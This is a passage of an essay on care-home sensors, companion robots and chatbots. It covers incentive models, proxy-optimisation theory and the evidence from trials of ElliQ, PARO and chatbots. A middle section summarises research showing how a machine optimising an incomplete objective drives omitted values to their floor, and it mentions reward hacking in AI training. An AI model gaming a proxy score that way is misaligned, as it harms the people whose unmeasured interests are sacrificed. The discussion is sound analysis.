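- α₁ is the bonus per unit of measured performance.
- B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on falls and on company. Assume that this employer wants what the residents want.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which further effort on each task gets more costly to the worker as she does more of it.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if they help each other.
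- r is the worker's aversion to risk.
- σ₁² is the variance of the error in measuring the first task.

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort the worker takes away from providing company for each extra unit she puts into preventing falls. The numerator is therefore the gain from preventing falls minus the loss from providing less company. The denominator reduces the bonus when the measure is noisy, because noise makes her pay depend partly on chance and she needs compensation for that risk.

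As an invented example, suppose the measure is perfect, so the formula's denominator is 1. An extra unit of effort on preventing falls is worth 4 and takes half a unit of effort away from keeping residents company. If company is also worth 4 per unit, the best bonus is 4 − 2 = 2, half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If company is worth 10 per unit, the best bonus is 4 − 5 = −1, which means the employer should in theory pay staff less when residents fall less. Nobody would do that, and staff could earn more by neglecting fall prevention, so the sensible bonus is zero.

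The measurement error σ₁² appears only in the denominator, so even a sensor that counted every fall perfectly would not turn a harmful bonus into a useful one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a starker result about a contractor renovating a house. The contractor will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix of speed and care. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, the contractor earns more for every hour moved from care to speed, and so moves them all. If a job done without any care is worthless, the owner would have done better to pay only the fixed wage. Real carers are less indifferent to how they divide their time, and many would sit with a crying resident whatever the bonus. But a night roster that leaves no time for this can have the same effect as the contractor's bonus.

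There is evidence that people shift effort in this way. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories and found that a bonus for quantity lowered quality. In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) studied American nursing homes after the government began to publish report cards on them. Scores improved on the published aspects of quality and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality, so they had probably shifted attention from the unpublished aspects to the published ones.

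Report cards also did some good. According to *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, earlier studies found that homes used fewer physical restraints and that fewer residents were in pain, largely because of real changes in care. But homes supply much of the data used to judge them, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites earlier work that found substantial underreporting on at least some indicators. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes respond to inspection by adding staff, admitting fewer people and temporarily discharging more. A better score may reflect better care, attention taken from something else, or a change in who was in the building and what staff recorded.

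The multitask model also supports a good argument for makers of care-giving AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that rewards for the first do not draw effort away from the second. Giving fall detection to a machine and companionship to a carer divides the work this way. But this division requires keeping the carer's job, which the single-number argument is used to justify eliminating.

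### Sixty minutes

A smaller example leaves out pay. A carer has 60 minutes to split between preventing falls and keeping a resident company. Each activity is worth the square root of the minutes spent on it, so the first few minutes do the most good, and the total value is the sum of the two. The home measures only the value from preventing falls.

| Minutes on falls / company | Falls part | Total | Change in falls part | Change in total |
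|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 5.48 | 10.95 | – | – |
| 45 / 15 | 6.71 | 10.58 | +22% | −3% |
| 55 / 5 | 7.42 | 9.65 | +35% | −12% |
| 60 / 0 | 7.75 | 7.75 | +41% | −29% |

Moving all 30 minutes from company to preventing falls raises the measured part of the total value by 41% but lowers the total by 29%. Most of that loss comes from moving the last five minutes, which reduces the total by 1.91 units, compared with 1.30 for the first 25, because those five are the only minutes of company the resident has left.

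The starting point matters just as much. A carer who spent only 10 minutes on falls and 50 on company could switch to 30 minutes on each, raising the falls part by 73% and the total by 7%. In a home that has neglected falls, working to lower the fall rate therefore improves care overall until the carer's time reaches the balanced split, but staff can't tell from the fall rate alone when that happens.

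The example also assumes that falls and company matter equally. If preventing falls matters more than about 2.4 times as much as company, 60/0 is better than 30/30. Someone could reasonably weigh them that way for a resident with brittle bones who dislikes conversation. The 41% figure can't show whether 60/0 is better, because it stays the same however much company matters.

### An objective with something missing

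In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that pushes such a trade as far as it can. The world in their model has *L* attributes, and a person wants more of every one, but increasing any of them uses up some of a limited shared budget. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps improving that objective indefinitely.

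The first result has a short proof. Suppose the machine has reached its best state and some omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some of the budget, which the machine could use to raise an attribute that counts toward its score. Its score would go up, so the earlier state was not the best. Every omitted attribute must therefore end at its floor, as company does in the 60/0 split.

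A floor may be tolerable. The resident in the example loses 29% and no more, because nobody can spend less than zero minutes with her. The second result gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit:

1. Choose any level of well-being as the least acceptable. Assume that the states which are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
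2. Among those acceptable states, one scores highest on the machine's objective.
3. From that state, take a little from an omitted attribute whose floor is low enough and give it to one that counts. The new state is possible and scores higher, so it cannot be among the acceptable ones.
4. A machine that approaches its highest possible score must at some point pass the best acceptable score. From then on, the person is below the chosen level.

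The argument works for any level, however low, as long as the omitted attribute's minimum is lower. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that without the assumption in step 1, the loss is not guaranteed for some incomplete objectives.

An incomplete objective can still do good at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements leave the person better off if the objective covers the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, and the machine wastes nothing. The move from 10/50 to 30/30 is an example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that a flawed objective can improve on the present if the machine's capabilities are limited enough, and calls this "Goldilocks' Law". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in the training of AI models, where the score tracks real quality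 early on but diverges from it under strong optimisation.

The harm also doesn't arise if the omitted attributes stay constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in this case, with a suitable objective, every gain in the score is a gain for the person. A home that adds sensors without changing human care comes close to meeting this condition, because residents have about as much company as before, though a camera may still reduce their privacy. If the home then replaces night staff with the sensors, residents lose company, and a better score no longer ensures that they are better off.

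The theorem also concerns an optimiser that never stops, which a bedroom sensor is not. The nearest equivalent in a care home is an organisation that cuts staffing year after year based on the same figure. Staff resignations, complaints from families and managers' changes of mind can interrupt those cuts, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that regularly revising the objective can keep it useful. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction in which such an organisation will drift than of how far it will go.

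Adding the missing attribute to the objective may not be enough, because the objective can still weigh the attributes wrongly. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, which discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful, the philosopher Neth (2026) objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) followed up on that objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* by studying objectives that include everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. They found that these can also lead to very bad outcomes if one of the efficient compromises is very bad. Their example is a restaurant that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and ends up serving as many meals as it can to people who hate them. They stress that they have shown only that such objectives exist, not that they are likely.

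In the 60-minute example, a home that gave falls three times the weight of company would spend 54 minutes on preventing falls and 6 on company. If the two really matter equally, the resident loses 11% of the possible benefit, compared with 29% when the home doesn't count company at all. So it is worth counting company, even with the wrong weight.

### When safety makes room for company

Defenders of monitoring can reply that safety and company compete in all these models but often don't in practice. A resident who hasn't broken a hip can walk to the lounge, and staff have time to talk to someone when they aren't waiting for an ambulance. Company can also prevent falls, because a carer who sits with a resident may notice that she has become unsteady. In the multitask formula, this makes C₁₂ negative and raises the best bonus for preventing falls.

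A machine can also change how much a carer can do in the available time. Suppose a sensor makes each minute of falls work three times as productive. The carer can then do 60 minutes' worth of falls work in 20, which raises the falls part of the total by 41% from its level under the 30/30 split. The effect on the total depends on what happens to the other 40 minutes.

| What the home does | Minutes on falls / company | Change in falls part | Change in total |
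|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full hour | 20 / 40 | +41% | +28% |
| Withdraws 20 minutes | 20 / 20 | +41% | +12% |
| Withdraws 40 minutes | 20 / 0 | +41% | −29% |

In the middle row, the home has cut a third of the carer's time and the resident is still better off, so replacement is not necessarily harmful. On these numbers, the home could cut nearly 30 minutes before she was worse off overall. But the safety metric is the same in all three rows.

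To tell these cases apart, a home would have to track what happens to staff time. Rosters show how many hours the home pays for, and observers can count the minutes of conversation each resident gets before and after the machine arrives. Someone, preferably a person whose contract does not depend on the answers, also has to ask residents about loneliness, sleep and whether they feel looked after.

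To tell whether the outcomes compete, researchers would need to follow changes within the same homes, ideally choosing at random which homes get the machine first. Comparing different homes would not be enough, because a well-run home probably has both fewer falls and more conversation, even if every minute spent on one is taken from the other. The outcomes are competing if the counted one improves and the uncounted ones get worse while staffing stays the same, as in Lu's nursing homes. If both improve with the same staff, the machine has probably given them more time to keep residents company.

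The measurements also have to continue at the staffing level the home plans to keep. In a pilot that kept the full hour, residents would be safer and have more company, but the results would not show what happens if the home later cuts that hour by 40 minutes.

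## Which human care the machine is compared with

Whether residents gain or lose from a machine depends on the care they would have had without it. The second premise of the single-number argument is that the machine did better than this comparison care, and the fourth is that the benefit lasts after staff leave. Studies of companion robots rarely test either premise.

Researchers could compare a robot against no care, the care people now get, the care an adequately staffed service would give, or a cheap object such as a soft toy or a tablet. Suppose people with a companion robot average 48 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, where higher means lonelier. This score and the others in this table are invented.

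| Alternative to the robot | Average loneliness | The robot's 48 looks |
|---|---|---|
| No care | 55 | 7 points better |
| Care now given | 50 | 2 points better |
| Soft toy or tablet | 48 | no better |
| Adequately staffed care | 40 | 8 points worse |

All four rows can be true of the same robot. A charity with a long waiting list for visitors has good reason to look at the comparison with no care. A care home that wants to add robots to its present service needs the comparison with that service, and the comparison with a soft toy shows whether the electronics are worth paying for. A government planning care for the next twenty years should look at the comparison with adequately staffed care. That comparison is the hardest to make because researchers first have to find or fund somewhere with enough staff.

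### New York's 95%

ElliQ's best-known statistic comes from a 2023 press release, *NYSOFA's Rollout of AI Companion Robot ElliQ Shows 95% Reduction in Loneliness*. The New York State Office for the Aging (NYSOFA), which gives the robot to isolated older people, published the release with Intuition Robotics, which makes it.

Taken literally, the title means that loneliness fell by 95%. That is impossible on the UCLA scale, where even a fall from the highest score to the lowest is a reduction of only 75%. In the slides that the agency's director presented to state legislators, included in *Testimony of Greg Olsen* (Olsen, 2024), the claim is that 95% of clients "report that ElliQ is helpful in reducing loneliness and improving wellbeing". The 95% is therefore a share of clients, and someone who felt very slightly less lonely counts as much as someone whose life had changed.

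The figure also comes from rather few people. The state planned to hand out more than 800 robots, but *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) gives the sample as 107 users who had had a robot for at least 30 days. Even that number is uncertain, because the slides show shares of 59.12% and 36.50%. Those fit 81 and 50 answers out of 137, but neither fits a whole number of people out of 107.

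Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's co-founder, also describe a larger survey across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. ElliQ itself asked users the questions. Of the 278 people approached, 173 answered, and they had used the robot on more days than those who did not. Of those who answered, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that having the robot around made them less lonely. If none of the other 105 felt that way, the share would fall to about half of everyone approached. The survey also left out anyone who had given up on the robot within 30 days.

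Intuition Robotics' own account, *The Results Are In* (2023), gives the same 173 out of 278 but reports that ElliQ reduced loneliness "for 95.9% of respondents", rather than 80%. The higher figure presumably includes people who agreed only somewhat. On quality of life, 74% said that things were better or very much better, or 90% including those who answered "somewhat better".

None of this shows what would have happened without the robot, because the survey had no control group. *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years* (Fry, 2023) describes Dorothy Elicati, 84, who was widowed in November 2022 and had spent four months with ElliQ. She wondered whether she could have got through her grief without it. The robot may have helped, but many people become less lonely over the first year of bereavement. Separating the two effects would take a group of similar widows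 who had no robot.

Olsen's slides also credit animatronic pets with a "75% reduction in loneliness, isolation and pains". At a virtual senior centre, which runs live online classes, 84% of members reported less loneliness and 76% said they had made new friends. Different people answered different questions, so a legislator couldn't use these figures to judge whether ElliQ does more than an animatronic pet or a class with other people.

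Better evidence has been slow to arrive. A randomised trial of ElliQ began in March 2019, years before New York's announcement. According to the registry entry, Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, it enrolled 54 of a planned 100 people, all aged 70 or over and living alone. Half got the robot for eight weeks while the others waited for theirs, and the main outcome was loneliness on the UCLA scale. The registry lists the trial as completed, but no results seem to have been published. *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (Kang, Kim and Pelish, 2026) reports interviews with nine recipients, who found that the robot helped with loneliness but not with physical health. Two had returned it, and privacy was among their concerns.

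In *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship* (Demaitre, 2024), Broadbent said the next step was a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else". Two years later, the UTMB Sealy Center on Aging repeated the 95% figure as evidence of effectiveness in *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), an announcement recruiting participants for an eight-week study in people's homes. The study will look at how people use the robot and what doesn't fit into their day, but the announcement mentions no comparison group.

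Nobody has tried comparing the robots with human visits that cost the same. New York's programme cost $1.4 million over two years, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*, or about $1,680 for each of the 834 robots the state planned. Fry gives the median wage of American direct care workers as $15.43 an hour, so the same money would cover wages for roughly 109 hours per person, or about an hour a week. Travel and administration would reduce that, and the state would have to find the workers. Still, a weekly hour with the same visitor is a fairer comparison for a robot than no company at all.

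### A seal with its electronics switched off

PARO, a robotic baby seal that moves and makes sounds when people stroke it, has had a much more demanding test. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole institutions to each group instead of individuals. The trial included 415 residents with dementia at 28 care facilities in Queensland, Australia. Of these, 138 got PARO, 140 got the same seal with its artificial intelligence disabled, and 137 had usual care. Residents in the two seal groups spent 15 minutes with their seal on three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a total of seven and a half hours each, with nobody leading the sessions.

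On video, residents with PARO, the robotic seal, showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents receiving usual care. Its only clear advantage over the same seal switched off was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between any of the groups. A buyer who saw only the comparison with usual care might credit the robotics with benefits that came largely from having something soft to hold. The extra engagement could still matter a great deal to a resident who otherwise talks to nobody all afternoon.

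*The cost effectiveness of using PARO, a therapeutic robotic seal*, an economic study of the same trial, put the extra cost over usual care at 50.47 Australian dollars per resident for PARO and 37.26 for the plush version. Each point of reduced agitation cost about 13 dollars with either seal, although the differences in agitation used in that calculation were not statistically significant. In *New research shows that robotic animals could be the way to go*, Moyle told Aged Care Guide that staff should use PARO when they are busy elsewhere, and that it should not replace their time.

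Other trials have compared the seal with livelier alternatives. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a 2021 meta-analysis, lists comparisons with reading sessions and a choice of crafts, films or bingo. In one trial, residents touched and talked to PARO more than they did to the resident dog. In 2026, *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* reported on 85 people in six group homes, who had the seal either once or three times a week for a month. Carers' burden fell significantly in the homes with three sessions a week. The difference in residents' symptoms was not significant, which the researchers attributed to the size of the trial. Since every home had a seal, the trial can't show whether a toy would have relieved the carers as much.

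Reviews have found few studies of robots for loneliness, and the results are mixed. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, published in May 2026, found one study of a humanoid robot and three of robotic pets. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 people living alone, in which the half who had an AI care robot improved significantly more on loneliness, isolation and depression than the other half. With another robot, Hyodol, the reductions in loneliness and depression were not significant.

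An ordinary smart speaker is a useful standard of comparison for these products. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports that their average loneliness score fell from 1.85 to 1.65 over three months, and that it fell further among those whose Echo had a screen. One man used his to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time, so some of the screen's benefit may have come from contact with family.

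### Better than nothing

Defenders of companion robots often concede that a robot is worse company than a person, but they argue that many older people have no one to keep them company. If nobody is coming to see a widow today, a machine that asks how she slept may make her day better and takes nothing from her. Olsen told Fry, when asked why the state doesn't send humans, that he couldn't "make somebody show up at Mrs. Jones' house". He also said the products should enhance human care, not replace it.

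An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), describes a household where this argument is strong. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, looks after him, and they could not find enough home care in New Hampshire. She wrote to a robotics professor for advice, and the couple are now trialling a wheeled robot from the university. Several times a day, it leads Brian through exercises or reminds him to eat and drink.

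It would be hard to tell the Marquises to wait for better staffing. But Brenda is there all day, and their robot only gives her some relief. Its success would not show that Brian could manage without her, even with the robot's help.

In *Alone Together* (2011), the sociologist Sherry Turkle warns that people who first call a robot better than nothing can come to prefer it to the company of other people. They also stop asking why no person was available. Families, managers and governments get used to the stopgap and come to see the lack of staff as unavoidable. ABC News attributes the shortage of home care aides in the United States to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads, all of which employers and governments can change.

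One reply is that older people need help now, before any reforms arrive. Refusing a robot to a lonely woman will not raise anyone's wages, and it would be unfair to make her go without so that the shortage stays visible. I find this convincing for the individual, but it doesn't answer Turkle's worry about the institution. An agency can give her the robot and keep her on the waiting list for a visitor. If it takes her off the list because she has a robot, it is using "better than nothing" to justify withholding human care.

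The argument applies only where the realistic alternative is no care, so it covers fewer people than those who use it sometimes suppose. A care home that already has a night carer can't use it to justify removing her, because the home would be causing the lack of care that the machine is supposed to improve on.

### When human care does harm

Human care can also be worse than nothing. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in six people aged 60 or over suffered some form of abuse in the community in the past year. In institutions such as nursing homes, two in three staff admitted to committing abuse in the past year. Among older residents and their representatives, 33.4% reported psychological abuse, 14.1% physical abuse and 11.6% neglect.

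These figures make it unreasonable to compare a machine with an imaginary carer who is always patient. A robot does not lose its temper at the end of a double shift, and some people would rather get help washing from a machine than from a stranger who is rough with them. But the two-in-three figure is the share of staff who admitted at least one act of abuse in a year, so it does not mean that two thirds of residents suffered abuse or that two thirds of care is abusive.

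A high rate of abuse does not show that having fewer carers would reduce it. Cutting a night shift removes kind carers as well as cruel ones, and leaves the remaining staff with more work and fewer people to witness abuse. Relatives commit much of the abuse in the community, and a visiting carer may be the only outsider who notices the bruises. A machine could help here too, but somebody would have to test whether it reduced abuse, because a lower fall rate or loneliness score would not show that.

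### The group most trials leave out

Even a trial with the right comparison care may not support replacement. A complete test would have three groups: people only, people plus machine, and machine only. Most trials include the first two, but to justify replacing carers, a trial must compare people only with machine only.

Write *P*, *PM* and *M* for the average well-being in the three groups, with higher scores better. Then

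*M* − *P* = (*PM* − *P*) − (*PM* − *M*)

The left side is the effect of replacing people with the machine. It equals the benefit of adding the machine (the first bracket) minus the loss from then removing the people (the second bracket). A trial comparing people alone with people plus the machine measures the benefit but gives no information about the loss.

Suppose well-being averages 60 with carers alone and 66 with carers and a robot, so the robot adds 6 points. If removing the carers lowers well-being by 3 points, residents end up at 63, and replacement has helped them. If it lowers well-being by 21, they end up at 45. The published result is "+6" in both cases. The Oxevision savings come from cutting one-to-one observation hours, and they likewise don't measure how losing those hours affects patients.

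Companies can mistake evidence for adding a machine to human care for evidence that it can replace that care. ElliQ's 2022 impact report says in its conclusion that most ways of helping lonely older people "have required significant human involvement", and that its user study shows a robot can be an effective solution. But the study did not take human involvement away from anyone. ElliQ users in New York had case managers who chose them for the programme, and some had regular visits from care workers.

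Some of the machines tested rely on human operators. In Japan, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* randomised 73 lonely people aged 65 or over to a small talking robot or a control group. The follow-up, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, describes the robot as "operator-mediated", meaning that human operators communicated through it. Any benefit therefore came from the robot and its operators together, and a buyer who dropped the operators to save money would be buying a service the trial did not test.

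Few institutions would remove all their human carers, so a realistic "machine only" group would be a service with fewer human hours. A group that lost the same hours but got no machine would also be a useful comparison. If that group did just as well, the lost hours had contributed little to the outcomes measured, and the institution could save the price of the machine as well as the cost of the hours.

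### Testing for "no worse"

A home that wants to replace some human care with a machine needs to show that residents are not appreciably worse off, but it doesn't need to prove that the machine is better. Medical researchers use a non-inferiority trial for this kind of question, to test whether a new treatment that is cheaper or easier than the standard one works nearly as well.

Before a non-inferiority trial starts, researchers set a margin, the largest loss they would still accept as "no worse". They then estimate the loss and its 95% confidence interval. The new option passes only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

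Suppose a home replaces its evening visits with a companion robot and accepts a loss of up to 3 points on the UCLA scale. Three invented trials might come out like this:

| Trial | Estimated loss | 95% interval | Significantly worse? | Passes the 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 point | −5 to 7 | No | No |
| Large | 1 point | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| Very large | 2 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |

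The small trial is the most likely to mislead a manager. It found "no significant difference" between the robot and the visits, but its results are compatible with residents being 7 points lonelier with the robot. Similarly, PARO did not clearly beat the plush seal on most measures, but this does not prove that the two are equally good.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / Δ²

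where Δ is the margin and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of passing if the robot really is as good, and at most a 2.5% chance if the true loss is as large as the margin. With a standard deviation of 10 and a margin of 3, each group needs about 175 people. Residents of the same home tend to resemble one another, so a trial that randomises whole homes needs more. With 15 residents per home and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.05), it needs about 300 residents in 20 homes for each group. Moyle and colleagues managed 415 residents in 28 facilities, so a trial with 600 in 40 would be ambitious but not absurd. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would quadruple the numbers.

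In such a trial, homes could withdraw one defined task, such as the evening visit, and keep staff on call so that frail people are not left alone with a robot. They would need to record how much human contact residents actually had, because a carer who feels sorry for a resident and visits anyway makes the groups more alike. This hides a benefit in an ordinary trial, but in a non-inferiority trial it can hide a harm and make the machine more likely to pass.

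Passing also means little if the robot was compared with poor human care, such as a visitor who stays two minutes and looks at her phone. And if each new arrangement only has to be within 3 points of the last, five rounds of cuts could leave residents almost 15 points lonelier without any trial failing. Statisticians call this biocreep, and it is a numerical version of Turkle's worry. One safeguard is to compare every new arrangement with a well-staffed service, even after most homes have stopped providing one.

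## Whether machines displace human contact, and what is lost

Care homes count injuries, but few record how long anyone spent with a resident, so there is little direct evidence on whether machines displace human care. The indirect evidence comes from economists, who have counted the staff of homes that bought robots, and psychologists, who have given people chatbots or taken them away, then asked how lonely they felt and how much they saw other people.

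### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots in nursing homes since 2015. Homes that buy robots are larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, so simply comparing them with homes without robots would be misleading. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a home more likely to own robots but does not otherwise affect its staffing. The variable is the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets and proportions of old people, so if homes had more staff in prefectures that planned more subsidies, the robots are a plausible reason.

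Of the 857 homes in the 2017 data, 26% had a robot, most often a monitor. Eggleston and colleagues estimate that adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. Managers also became less likely to call staff retention a problem. All the additional staff were on non-regular contracts, which are often part-time and carry fewer benefits.

These results are evidence against the fear that robots drive carers out of their jobs, but they measure the number of workers, not the hours worked. The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them non-regular, and adoption roughly doubled the number of non-regular workers. Suppose a home replaces 12 people who each work 20 hours a week with 24 who each work 10. Its head count rises from 42 to 54, or 29%, but residents get the same number of hours of care, with the part-time hours split among twice as many people.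 Eggleston and colleagues had no data on hours and say that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. They also found no significant effect on revenue growth, so it is hard to see how homes could have paid for a quarter more hours.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. A comparison without the instrumental variable found only 3 to 8% more staff. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble hiring were keener to buy robots, which would hide the benefit in that comparison. They may be right, but the instrumental-variable estimate, a rise of more than a quarter, is a lot to attribute to devices whose subsidy was typically capped at about $1,000 each.

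The Japanese homes in this study also have unusual reasons not to cut staff. They are non-profit by law, must keep at least one carer or nurse for every three residents, and struggle to fill vacancies. A for-profit chain under looser rules might use the same robots to cut staff.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that those with more robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure sores, the wounds people get from lying too long in one position. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports drops of 26% in sores, 7% in night-time falls and 3% in full-time care workers. But Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's summary for the Cato Institute links robots that help residents move about to more falls. The sample was only 265 homes, according to I Advance Senior Care's *Using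 Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*, and all these findings are correlations.

Extra staff could explain the fall in pressure sores. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality*, which covers more than 1,000 Japanese homes, reports fewer sores in homes with more staff per resident. It found no such link for restraints, so the monitors may partly explain the drop in restraint use. Staff who are alerted when a resident leaves her bed have less reason to restrain her.

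Lee and colleagues also conclude that robots let care workers put more effort into "human touch" tasks. Their surveys asked how much homes used robots for communication, mobility and transfers, and the robots' share of each task rose as homes adopted robots designed for it. But communication is a human-touch task, so a robot that takes over more of it may be displacing the human contact it is supposed to make time for. The most direct evidence about displaced contact is a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, in which 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the number of visits to residents' rooms.

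### When the robot needs looking after

The anthropologist James Wright watched staff use robots in a Japanese care home and describes the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The home tried a lifting robot called Hug, the robotic seal PARO and Pepper, a humanoid that led exercise classes. Staff stopped using Hug within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper could demonstrate the exercises, but a care worker had to stand beside it and copy them so that residents would join in. One resident became so attached to PARO that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff also had to monitor how people treated PARO. Wright concluded that the robots added work and left less time for residents.

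Much of the apparent conflict between Wright and the economists comes from their having studied different machines. The strongest results in the surveys are for monitors, which sit in the room and need little attention. Only 3.3% of the 2017 homes had a non-wearable lifting robot, and 2.8% had a communication robot. Wright studied these rarer machines, which demand more of staff. Eggleston and colleagues themselves cite reviews in which robots created work through technical faults, maintenance and the need for staff to mediate between robot and resident.

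The remaining difference comes from what each method can detect. A survey can show that a home with robots employs more people, but not whether the staff are chatting to residents or charging batteries. Head count could rise because robots make the job more attractive, or because they add work that requires more part-timers. One ethnography can't establish how common this added work is, but it does show that a home can have more staff and still have less human contact.

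In South Korea, local governments give older people who live alone a talking doll called Hyodol, made to look like a small grandchild. It reminds them to take their medicine, plays songs, and alerts a care worker if it detects no movement for a long time. Evaluations have mostly measured depression, loneliness and quality of life, with mixed results. They provide less evidence on whether social workers still visit when they can check a doll's data from the office. In a survey of 104 Koreans aged 65 and over, 29.8% worried that care robots would mean fewer people coming to see them, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026).

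### Trials of companion chatbots

Researchers have run much larger randomised trials of chatbots, though mainly on students and working-age adults who don't need care. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

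The trial's best-known finding is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers randomised only whether people used text or voice and what they talked about. Participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led some of them to use the chatbot more, rather than the extra use making them feel worse.

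*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults had a short conversation every weekday with a chatbot randomly set somewhere between cold and effusive. In the first session, people found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the friendlier models felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and their emotional and social health was no better. A developer who judged these models only by how engaging people found the first conversation would have picked the ones that produced more attachment and no lasting benefit.

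Neither trial compared the chatbot with a person. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one that did. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam improved mood more than journaling did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, but students were more likely to return support to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need the chance to give something back.

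This result should be treated with caution. In what appears to be a comment on the same trial, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the human pairs had met briefly face to face and that the bot may not have remembered earlier sessions. It also cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger. Students surrounded by possible friends are also in a very different position from a housebound widow, for whom UBC's researchers think a chatbot could be more useful.

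A chatbot can also encourage people to connect with each other. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 486 students either got an app for six weeks or went on a waiting list. The app's chatbot suggested things like complimenting someone. Loneliness fell in both groups, slightly faster among students with the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a comparison with a waiting list can't separate the app's effect from the effect of being given something to do. Still, the direction of the result is encouraging for designers who want their product to lead to human contact.

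The trial most relevant to care homes studied AI assistants rather than AI companions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person and became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, or one point on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two weeks after the study, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

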